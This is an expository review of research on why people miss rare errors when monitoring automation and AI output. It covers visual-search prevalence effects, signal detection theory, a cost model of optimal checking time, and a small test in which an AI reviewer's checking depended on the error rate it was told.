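Wickens and colleagues use eye movements to explain why people miss rare events in plain view. Their model, N-SEEV, is named for noticing and four influences on where people look. Salience is how much a place stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving one's gaze there, which grows with distance. Expectancy is how often something changes there, and value is how much it matters to see a change there. The model computes a weighted sum in which salience, expectancy and value make a person more likely to look at a place and effort makes them less likely to.

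The model simulates an eye that moves around a cockpit twice a second according to these influences. At some point an event appears, and the model counts it as noticed if the eye lands on it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers ran each situation 1,000 times and took the share of runs in which the event was missed as the predicted miss rate. They set the event's expectancy to 0 for a first surprise and to 0.2 for a later one.

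They tested the model on three comparisons from the pooled studies: first events against later events, events outside the cockpit against events inside it, and flights with the highway display against flights without it. The six predicted miss rates had a correlation of 0.73 with the observed rates. All six were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

The correlation rests on only six points. If the predictions were unrelated to the results, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would still arise about one time in ten, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.97. The researchers had fitted the model to other experiments first, but they admit that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was its good fit to that earlier data and to the pooled studies, so the test was not fully independent.

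The model underestimated the effect of expectancy, which the researchers call a slight anomaly. The observed gap between first and later events outside the window was 27 points, 2.7 times the predicted gap, which implies a prediction of about 10 points. The researchers suggest that the highway display may explain the difference, or that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones because a person who has never seen a failure may not consider it possible. The rough calculation without the highway display also gives a gap of about 10 points, so the display alone could account for the discrepancy, without assuming that the first failure is special.

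The model also implies that people's catch rate would level off as AI improved instead of dropping towards zero. Expectancy cannot fall below zero, and even at zero people still look at a place because it is conspicuous, important or close to something else. In the model, the catch rate falls by about 10 points when an event goes from somewhat surprising to wholly unexpected, and it falls no further if the event becomes even rarer.

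That prediction only partly applies to document review. In the model, looking at something is the same as noticing it, which is reasonable for a light that comes on. But a reviewer who reads an AI's draft line by line may look directly at a wrong figure and still accept it. Catching the error also requires a step such as opening the source to check the figure. The model might describe whether a reviewer opens the source, since that also takes effort and depends on the expected reward, but no one has tested it for that.

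### What one failure per person can measure

A single-failure experiment measures what share of people catch their first error after half an hour or an hour without one. That share can differ greatly from any one person's chance of catching such an error. If 34 percent of participants catch it, each person may have had a 34 percent chance, or about a third may be careful people who always catch such errors while the rest never do.

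If a third of reviewers catch the only error in an experiment, each reviewer may have a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, or a third of reviewers may catch every error and the rest none. The data would look identical in both cases. If one reviewer then handled ten errors over several months, the first assumption implies a 98 percent chance of catching at least one, which would alert the organization that its AI sometimes fails. Under the second, two-thirds of reviewers would catch none and report that the AI was perfect. The truth is probably in between. Bailey found that people with more trust and confidence in automation monitored it worse, and Sibley and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt systems to the individual operator. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes both complacency and automation bias to a mix of personal, situational and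 machine-related factors. Experiments would have to expose each person to several errors to measure how much the personal factors matter.

Experiments with a single failure also don't measure how people behave after it. A reviewer who is shown one AI error a week will face about 50 in a year, and only one of those is a first failure. Even a severe first-failure effect would therefore barely change how many errors the reviewer misses that year. That total depends mostly on how often the reviewer catches the later errors, which depends on how long noticing an error keeps a person alert.

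Evidence from automated driving suggests that a failure reduces trust only briefly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment with groups of 20 people, trust dropped significantly after the first failure. Ten seconds after a second failure ended, trust had already begun to rise significantly, and it kept rising at later measurements while the system worked. If vigilance returns to its earlier level as quickly as trust does, a reviewer who sees an error will be no more vigilant a week later than before it, and will catch later errors at about the same rate as the first.

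It could be higher than that, because a reviewer who has caught several errors knows what they look like and where they tend to occur, or lower, because a reviewer who has missed them all has only gained confidence, as the participants in Sibley and colleagues' experiment did. Experience with a highly reliable system also made Bailey's participants worse, even though the experiment lasted only a few sessions.

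Participants in these experiments also have more reason than an ordinary clerk to expect a failure, so the laboratory figures may overstate how often clerks notice one. On the other hand, nobody in a laboratory suffers if an error gets through, while a pharmacist who misses an overdose may harm a patient and lose a licence. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to supplement their simulator studies with accident reports from real operations. They dropped the idea because the pilots eventually noticed the problem in nearly all the relevant accidents, and the records did not show how long that had taken.

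## How much more often do people miss things that are rare?

Experiments with a single failure usually have no condition in which the same failure is common, so they can't show how many people missed it because it was rare. Visual search experiments do make that comparison. People look through pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and the experimenter varies the prevalence, which is the share of pictures that contain a target. People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is lower, which researchers call the prevalence effect. If we treat an AI's errors as the targets, the prevalence is 1 percent when the AI is 99 percent accurate.

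In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) used displays somewhat like the images airport baggage screeners see. People missed about 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and about 30 percent when one in a hundred displays did. At those rates, people searching 10,000 displays would miss 350 of 5,000 targets in the first case and 30 of 100 in the second, so making targets fifty times rarer would make misses only about twelve times rarer.

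Another of their experiments mixed targets that appeared in 44, 10 and 1 percent of displays, and people missed 11, 25 and 52 percent of them, respectively. They missed about half of the rarest targets even though they had constant reason to search, since more than half of the displays contained some target (assuming no display held two). By analogy, a reviewer who finds misspelt names in an AI's output every day may still be poor at spotting a wrong dose that turns up twice a year.

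### A phone game with 78 forbidden items

Measuring detection far below 1 percent prevalence takes a great many trials. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from the phone game Airport Scanner. Players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage for objects such as guns, dynamite and oversized bottles. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. This logarithmic relationship accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in detection (adjusted R² = 0.92).

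The game had 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15 percent of searches. Players found these rare items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), a summary supplied by Duke University. Half of the bags contained a forbidden item, so the researchers could rule out a general loss of vigilance as the cause.

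A drop this steep can cancel the benefit of having fewer items to find. An item that appears in 1 percent of bags appears 100 times in 10,000 bags, and players who catch 92 percent of them miss 8. An item that appears in 0.15 percent of bags appears 15 times, and players who catch 27 percent miss 11. This calculation exaggerates the contrast because it applies each group's average detection rate to an item at the edge of the group. Still, if people reviewing AI output behaved like these players, improving the AI's accuracy from 99 to 99.85 percent might barely reduce the number of errors they miss.

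The dataset was large enough that sampling error is not a concern. Duke reported 20 million searches, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million. It is less clear why players missed the rare items. The researchers analysed an existing game, so the rare items may have differed from the common ones in other ways, such as how hard they were to see. Many players had probably also never learned what the rarest items looked like, since an item that appears in 0.15 percent of bags would turn up only once or twice in 1,000 rounds. Reviewers of a very accurate AI would have the same problem because they would see few examples of its mistakes.

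### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a person might miss more targets. One is lower sensitivity, which means the person is worse at telling targets from everything else. The other is a stricter criterion, which means the person can tell them apart as well as before but needs more evidence before reporting a target. A stricter criterion also leads to fewer false alarms.

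The broadest evidence suggests that people miss rare targets more often because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1 to 30 percent and a prevalence of 40 to 60 percent. At low prevalence the criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably.

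The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the shift. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are the more likely explanation. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 percent.

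People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence changed how long people took to answer "no target" but not how long they took to find a target. They concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion for judging each item and a quitting threshold, which determines when a person gives up. Eye tracking fits this account, since people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. Quitting may matter less when the items on screen are moving, as *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues.

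### How many errors would an ideal checker catch?

A stricter criterion can be the right response when errors are rare. Suppose the checker's impression of how suspicious each AI output is can be written as a number *x*. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on 2 for errors, so the checker's sensitivity is 2. The checker flags every output whose *x* is above some cutoff, and that cutoff is the criterion.

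An error is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely as a correct output to give an impression of strength *x*. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the odds that a particular output is wrong are this ratio multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). Flagging it is worthwhile if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Solving for *x* gives

best cutoff = 1 + ½ × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

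and the catch rate is the share of the errors' bell curve that lies above the cutoff. The table applies the formula to 10,000 outputs.

| Outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Best cutoff | Catch rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.00 | 84% | 4,207 | 793 |
| 10% | Same as a false alarm | 2.10 | 46% | 461 | 161 |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.30 | 10% | 10 | 5 |
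| 0.1% | Same as a false alarm | 4.45 | 0.7% | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 100 false alarms | 0.99 | 84% | 84 | 1,583 |
| 0.1% | 100 false alarms | 2.15 | 44% | 4 | 157 |

The checker is equally able in every row. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal checker's catch rate falls from 46 percent to under 1 percent as errors go from one in ten to one in a thousand. An output with a suspicion of 3 ranks higher than 84 percent of errors, but at an error rate of 0.1 percent it has only about a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the ideal checker lets it through. A very low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a checker was careless.

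If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal checker catches 84 percent of errors at an error rate of 1 percent, and 44 percent at 0.1 percent. It also raises many false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each one takes to resolve.

### Do people behave like the ideal checker?

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 drivers clips from dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and asked whether they saw a hazard such as a pedestrian or a braking car. The drivers missed 18 percent of hazards in a session where half of the clips contained one, and 40 percent in a session where 4 percent did. Their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent of safe clips when hazards were rare, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two sessions (2.3 and 2.5).

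An ideal observer with that sensitivity who weighed misses and false alarms equally would catch about 88 percent of the hazards at 50 percent prevalence and about 50 percent at 4 percent. The drivers caught 82 and 60 percent. They adjusted in the right direction, but only a little more than half as far as the ideal observer would. Caring more about misses would not explain this, because the drivers reported hazards too readily only when hazards were rare, and too seldom when they were common.

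In another experiment, 32 people missed 37 percent of hazards at 10 percent prevalence and 57 percent at 1 percent. An ideal observer with similar sensitivity and equal costs would have missed about 70 percent at 1 percent. Actual catch rates may therefore decline more slowly than in the equal-cost rows of the table. But each person saw only five hazards at 1 percent prevalence, so one miss changed that person's rate by 20 percentage points.

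Half of the 32 participants had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but it made no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Kosovicheva and colleagues also cite earlier research in which changing the rewards and penalties shifted the criterion less than changing the prevalence did. Telling reviewers that a missed error is 100 times as bad would probably not produce the jump from 10 to 84 percent that the table shows.

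### Hasty answers

People may sometimes see the target but press the wrong key, because answering "no" becomes a habit after hundreds of pictures without a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 people who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and food. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

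| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns are for the people who could correct their answers. They reversed most of their misses on the rarest targets, and nearly all of their corrections were of misses. People without the correction key took longer on the picture after a miss than on the picture before the miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong, so some of them had apparently noticed. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct their answers.

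That conclusion is stronger than the data support. After corrections, people still missed 10 percent of the rarest targets and 4 percent of the common ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still often miss some types of rare target when they can correct themselves, and the road-hazard research supports them. Kosovicheva and colleagues let people change each answer before moving on, but they still missed 34 percent of hazards at 4 percent prevalence and 18 percent at 50 percent. Researchers also disagreed about whether people miss rare targets because they answer too fast. In another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, penalties for answering too fast slowed people down, but they still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff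 suggested that people might have waited before starting to search instead of searching for longer.

Hasty answers probably explain many misses when the target is obvious and people spend only a couple of seconds on each picture. Someone who approves hundreds of short AI outputs an hour may make the same kind of slip. An undo button would help with those slips, but not with errors the reviewer never noticed.

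### Trained searchers

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices across their studies.

The evidence closest to the error rates of a very accurate AI comes from mammography. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. An AI that made errors at that rate would be 99.6 or 99.7 percent accurate. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic, but 12 percent of the same cancers in a setting where cancers were common. These readers knew what to look for, and a missed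 cancer mattered. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because clinics also differ from tests in other ways, such as interruptions and time pressure.

An earlier study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff saw this as support for their view, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and have little reason to answer hastily. The two results may also be compatible. If readers need more evidence before they report disease but can still recognize it equally well, they will miss more cases while a measure of their ability stays the same.

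Adding people can lead to more misses if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether blood cells were cancerous. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51 percent of those, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Voting amplifies the more common response, which here was to miss the cancerous cell. Letting a single objection stop the process avoids this, as the EU does by requiring two people to confirm a remote identification.

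Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other ways to reduce the effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That method interrupted the search with bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. False alarms also rose, as would be expected if people had become more willing to report a target. Airports similarly plant images of weapons among real bags. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by making positive cases more common in labellers' feedback.

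### How feedback changes the effect

Most reviewers of AI output never learn whether they were right to approve something, and this may partly protect them from missing more errors when errors are rare. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they were right, people missed 27 percent of hazards at 4 percent prevalence and 24 percent at 50 percent, not a significant difference. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted more when people got feedback on every trial. They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the effect in workplaces where people get little.

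People miss rare targets more often even without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and the blood-cell students received none after practice, yet both groups missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. The researchers had told both groups how common targets would be. A reviewer who knows from a product's documentation that an AI is 99.9 percent accurate is in a similar position.

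Reviewers probably learn about their false alarms sooner and more often than about their misses. If they doubt a correct figure and open the source, they see at once that it was correct, but if they approve a wrong one, they may find out months later from a customer, or never. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that drivers have the same problem, because they notice when they brake for nothing, and that this may make them less likely to respond to real hazards.

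When something becomes rare, people without feedback can also become more willing to report it. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify coloured dots as blue or purple, and as blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. A reviewer who has seen no real mistake for weeks might likewise start to treat awkward wording as an error. Caruso and colleagues note that recent search experiments without feedback have not reliably produced this effect, so it may be specific to judgments where the line between categories is unclear.

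### From searching pictures to checking an AI

Researchers have combined rare targets with automated advice in experiments on computer-aided detection, software that marks possible cancers in mammograms. When the software fails, people who use it miss more cancers and raise more false alarms, which *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes as over-reliance. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that strong warnings about the software's failings reduced misses when cancers were common, but did not offset the high miss rate when they were rare.

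These experiments concern how rare cancer is, which is different from how rare the software's errors are. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 mammograms show a cancer, and that the software marks 90 percent of the cancers and 5 percent of the healthy cases. Four of the 9,466 unmarked cases then contain a cancer, a prevalence of about 0.04 percent, which is a tenth of the prevalence in the full set. In the 534 marked cases, prevalence is about 7 percent. An accurate aid therefore splits the cases into a small group where targets are fairly common and a much larger group where they are almost absent, and all of the aid's misses are in the larger group.

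A person checking an AI's written work also starts from a proposed answer, while someone searching a picture does not. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse on the claims it got wrong than people who worked alone. Search experiments don't include this pull towards accepting an answer, so their miss rates may underestimate how often people miss an AI's mistakes. But a proposed answer also tells the checker exactly what to verify, and "Revenue was 4.2 billion" is easier to test than "Is there anything dangerous in this bag?"

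Whether the checker tests a claim against a source is often the main question, because many errors in text can't be detected without one. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and it could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. These rates don't predict how people would perform, but a person who doesn't remember the accounts couldn't detect the errors without opening them either.

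In signal detection terms, a reviewer who opens no source has a sensitivity close to zero for errors that can be found only by checking the source, and opening the source raises it sharply. The catch rate is then roughly the share of claims the reviewer looks up multiplied by the chance of recognizing an error once the source is open. If reviewers look up fewer claims when errors are rare, much as people searching an image may quit early, their sensitivity will fall along with prevalence. The visual search studies did not find such a fall in sensitivity.

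Reviewers can also do a lot of checking but choose the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed them.

AI errors have no fixed appearance either, whereas Fleck and Mitroff's participants knew they were looking for a tool. Variety does not seem to protect people, since the prevalence effect was still large when the road hazards included animals, pedestrians, loose objects and other cars. Variety may even make things worse, because a dangerous kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general, just as the rarest items in the airport game were far rarer than target items overall. An AI that is wrong in 1 percent of its outputs might invent a legal case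 in only one output in 10,000.

People also miss an AI's errors for reasons other than rarity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That is roughly the rate at which players found the rarest items in the airport game, though the planted errors were presumably much more common, since a physician in a study cannot read thousands of messages. The physicians were about equally likely to catch omissions and factual mistakes, whereas participants in the automation experiments overlooked a system's misses more often than its false alarms.

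To test the analogy directly, an experiment would have to vary how rare the AI's own errors are. Foroughi and colleagues did this with automated displays, but only down to an error rate of 5 percent. Bailey and Scerbo studied more reliable systems, but with cockpit displays instead of documents. Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay for a fallible AI tool, not whether they caught its errors. For written work, an experimenter could plant the same errors at rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent and record how often reviewers caught them and how often they opened the source. Even when errors were too rare to measure the catch rate precisely, how often reviewers opened the source would show whether they had stopped looking.

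## Is it a mistake to check less when the AI is almost always right?

Researchers can tell from a log of how often reviewers open the source that they have stopped looking, but not whether stopping was a mistake. In the signal detection calculation, an ideal checker missed a larger share of errors as errors became rarer. It may likewise be reasonable for people to spend less time looking for errors when they are rarer.

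Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that nobody can identify complacency without first working out how much monitoring would be optimal. Missing a failure does not prove complacency. If a technician can look at only one of twelve equally important gauges at a time, and warnings flash for only an instant, even a perfect division of attention will miss eleven warnings out of twelve. They also objected to the blame that the word carries. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

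Comparing people's monitoring with the optimum can change how we interpret an old experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applied the result to published data. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored inefficiently at first but improved over time. Growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse, so the article concluded that complacency did not fit the data.

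In that model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Other theorists argue that people should check a reliable aid less, as Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. *Counting the Bandages*, by Solomon Lijo, works out how much less someone should check an AI's drafts.

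### The best checking time

Suppose a share *q* of the AI's drafts contain an error, and the reviewer decides in advance to check each draft for *V* minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes *k* minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the reviewer has already looked. Then

chance of finding the error within *V* minutes = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

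This formula comes from Koopman's research for the US Navy on how to search for things. In Lijo's example *k* is 5 minutes, so a reviewer finds 18 percent of errors in one minute, 63 percent in five and 91 percent in twelve.

An error that the reviewer finds takes 10 minutes to repair, and one the reviewer misses takes up 600 minutes later, so each error found saves 590 minutes. If the AI is wrong on 10 percent of drafts, the first minute of checking has a 1.8 percent chance of finding an error and saves almost 11 minutes on average. If the AI is wrong on 0.1 percent, the first minute saves about 6 seconds on average.

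Each additional minute is worth less than the one before, because the reviewer has probably already found any error there was. The reviewer should stop when another minute saves less than a minute. Writing *R* for the repair time and *c* for the cost of an escaped error, this gives

break-even error rate = *k* / (*c* − *R*) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85 percent

best checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / break-even error rate)

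When *q* is below the break-even rate, the best checking time is zero. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 drafts.

| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 3,000 | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 1,000 | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 100 | 85 |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 10 | 10 |

At every error rate, this reviewer minimises the total time taken up by checking, repairs and escaped errors. If we looked only at the catch rate, the reviewer would seem to develop severe automation bias as the AI improves.

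### Faster but not cleaner

The number of escaped errors is the same in the first three rows because, whatever the AI's accuracy, the reviewer stops checking when the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error falls to 0.85 percent. Below that, another minute of checking isn't justified. With a more accurate AI, the reviewer reaches that point sooner. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, as long as the new rate is still above break-even.

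A company that adopts a better AI may therefore see its staff work faster while its customers find as many mistakes as before. Quality improves only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85 percent and the reviewer has stopped checking.

Making errors easier to find can justify longer checks. If links to the sources cut the average search from five minutes to one, the break-even rate falls to 0.17 percent. With an AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer should then check for 1.8 minutes instead of 0.8, and would miss 17 errors instead of 85.

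The break-even rate also depends on the loss a missed error causes. For an AI that is 99.9 percent accurate, checking is worthwhile only if that loss is more than about 84 hours. If the loss is 1,000 hours, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft, the same as for an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time and whose missed errors each lose 10 hours. So 99.9 percent accuracy is not by itself a reason to stop checking.

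### Changing the assumptions

The escape rate stays exactly constant only if the reviewer fixes the checking time in advance. Lijo also considers a reviewer who stops on finding an error. The escape rate is then 0.60 percent when the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time, 0.77 percent at 10 percent and 0.84 percent at 2 percent, so slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. This is because the model allows only one error per draft, so a repaired draft is clean, and a worse AI leads to more repaired drafts.

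How the chance of finding an error grows with checking time matters more. Suppose the reviewer has to understand a document before finding anything wrong with it, so the first minutes of checking are nearly useless. If the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−(*V*/5)²), and the costs stay the same, the best checking time is zero up to an error rate of about 1.3 percent and then jumps to 5.6 minutes. If the AI improved from just above that rate to just below it, a sensible reviewer would stop checking, and the share of drafts with an uncaught error would rise from about 0.4 to 1.3 percent. The reviewer's choice would still minimise the total cost.

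For any search curve, a reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will check no more than a well-informed reviewer and will let through at least as many errors. How much this mistake matters depends on the AI's true accuracy. In the original example, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is 0.1 percent does not check at all. Compared with the best policy, that reviewer loses about four seconds per draft if the true rate is 1 percent, and about 42 minutes if it is 10 percent.

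Trusting an AI too little also wastes time. A reviewer who spends 12.3 minutes on each of 10,000 drafts from a 99.9 percent accurate AI works for more than 2,000 hours and finds about nine errors, which saves about 90 hours. Lijo advises erring on the side of too much checking, because in his example the loss from overestimating the AI's accuracy tenfold is almost five times the loss from underestimating it tenfold. But that comparison applies to an AI that makes enough errors for reviewers to do some checking whichever mistake they make. If the AI is 99.9 percent accurate, underestimating its accuracy can waste a great deal of time, while overestimating it loses nothing here.

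### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs containing nine figures about three companies' finances. The reviewer could look up one line of the companies' accounts at a time. Its instructions set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

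When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the change was more abrupt than the model predicts. In 96 percent of reviews, it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. It looked up none in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2 percent, and all nine in every review at 10 percent or more. The reviewer seems to have compared only a complete check with no check, although at 2 and 5 percent a single lookup would have been slightly better than either.

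In another part of the test, 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent. The reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. Errors got through only when the reviewer had not looked up a line that would have exposed them.

In work on driver-assistance systems, Inagaki and Itoh (2013) distinguish overtrust, which is misjudging what a system can do, from overreliance, which concerns the action a person then takes. The AI reviewer's decision to skip checking was reasonable at the stated rate of 3 percent, which was below break-even, but that rate was wrong. Instructing the reviewer to treat claims about the track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

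This experiment provides little evidence about people, who may not do the arithmetic and who get tired. It also cannot show how many errors a reviewer would miss at low error rates when they know the true rate, because only one brief in the 2 and 5 percent conditions contained an error. Its main relevance to human reviewers is that telling them to be sceptical gives them no better estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

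### Can users know the error rate?

Even a reviewer who notices every error learns little about an AI's accuracy from a short run of good outputs. An AI that is 99 percent accurate has a 13 percent chance of making no errors in 200 outputs, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has an 82 percent chance. Reviewers who miss some errors learn even less. The table shows the chance that a reviewer sees no error in 200 outputs.

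| AI accuracy | Reviewer notices every error | Reviewer notices 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Less than 0.01% | 5% |
| 99% | 13% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 94% |

A reviewer who starts out thinking an AI is equally likely to be 99 or 99.9 percent accurate, and who notices every error, should be 86 percent confident in the higher figure after seeing no errors in 200 outputs. If the reviewer notices only 30 percent of errors, that confidence should be 63 percent. A reviewer who has stopped checking learns nothing about the AI's accuracy, because they would see no errors however many it made.

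The argument that checking less is rational has a serious difficulty. Under the model, a reviewer should stop checking when the error rate is low enough, but someone has to keep checking to know that it is. In Lijo's example, showing that the error rate is below break-even would take about 350 independently audited drafts with no failures. His formula for checking time also treats each draft separately, so it leaves out the value of what a check reveals about later drafts.

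Doubt about the error rate is a reason to check. In the model, an uncertain reviewer should use the average of the possible error rates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the AI is probably wrong on 0.1 percent of drafts but might be wrong on 10 percent. If the chance of the higher rate is more than about 8 percent, the average is above 0.85 percent, which is high enough to make some checking worthwhile.

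People do not necessarily think about rare errors this way. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared people who read a gamble's odds with people who learned them by sampling outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled chose as if they were less likely, partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcome at all. Someone who has seen ten outputs from a 99 percent accurate AI has about a 90 percent chance of having seen no errors.

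Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 near Doncaster, in which British railway workers had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed that they could do it again after lunch. The team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. One safe walk is almost no evidence that the next will be safe, because a walk with a 5 percent chance of an accident ends safely 19 times in 20.

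Other research suggests that people trust automation too little. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and react strongly when it fails. This need not conflict with the research on gambles, because a reviewer may treat the AI as flawless until the first visible error and then, for a while, as less reliable than it is. If the AI is more than 99 percent accurate, reviewers would spend most of their working time either treating it as flawless or regaining trust after an error.

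Researchers also distinguish between two skills in judging reliability. Sensitivity means that a person's estimate rises and falls with the system's true reliability, and calibration means that the estimate is close to the true figure. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both, varying how much people used a decision aid and how conspicuous its errors were. A reviewer deciding whether to check needs calibration, because the decision in the example depends on whether the error rate is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Knowing that one AI is better than another is not enough to make that decision.

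### Noticing that the AI has got worse

An error rate that starts below break-even may later rise above it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how large a decline in reliability has to be before people report it. Sixty people checked an aid's judgments about scratches on smartphone screens. The aid was 75 or 90 percent reliable during training, and then its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined.

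The researchers estimated how far an aid's accuracy had to drop for a typical participant to have an even chance of reporting a decline. After 100 screens, the estimate was 4.6 percentage points for the aid that began at 90 percent and 2.5 points for the one that began at 75 percent. After 20 screens, it was more than 15 points for both, though that figure is uncertain because the experiment did not include drops above 10 points.

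The fitted curves imply that, after 100 screens with no decline, a typical participant had about a 31 percent chance of reporting one for the 75 percent aid and a 9 percent chance for the 90 percent aid. Much of the difference in thresholds may therefore reflect how readily people reported a decline, rather than how well they spotted one. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reliable start leads people to dismiss early errors as chance.

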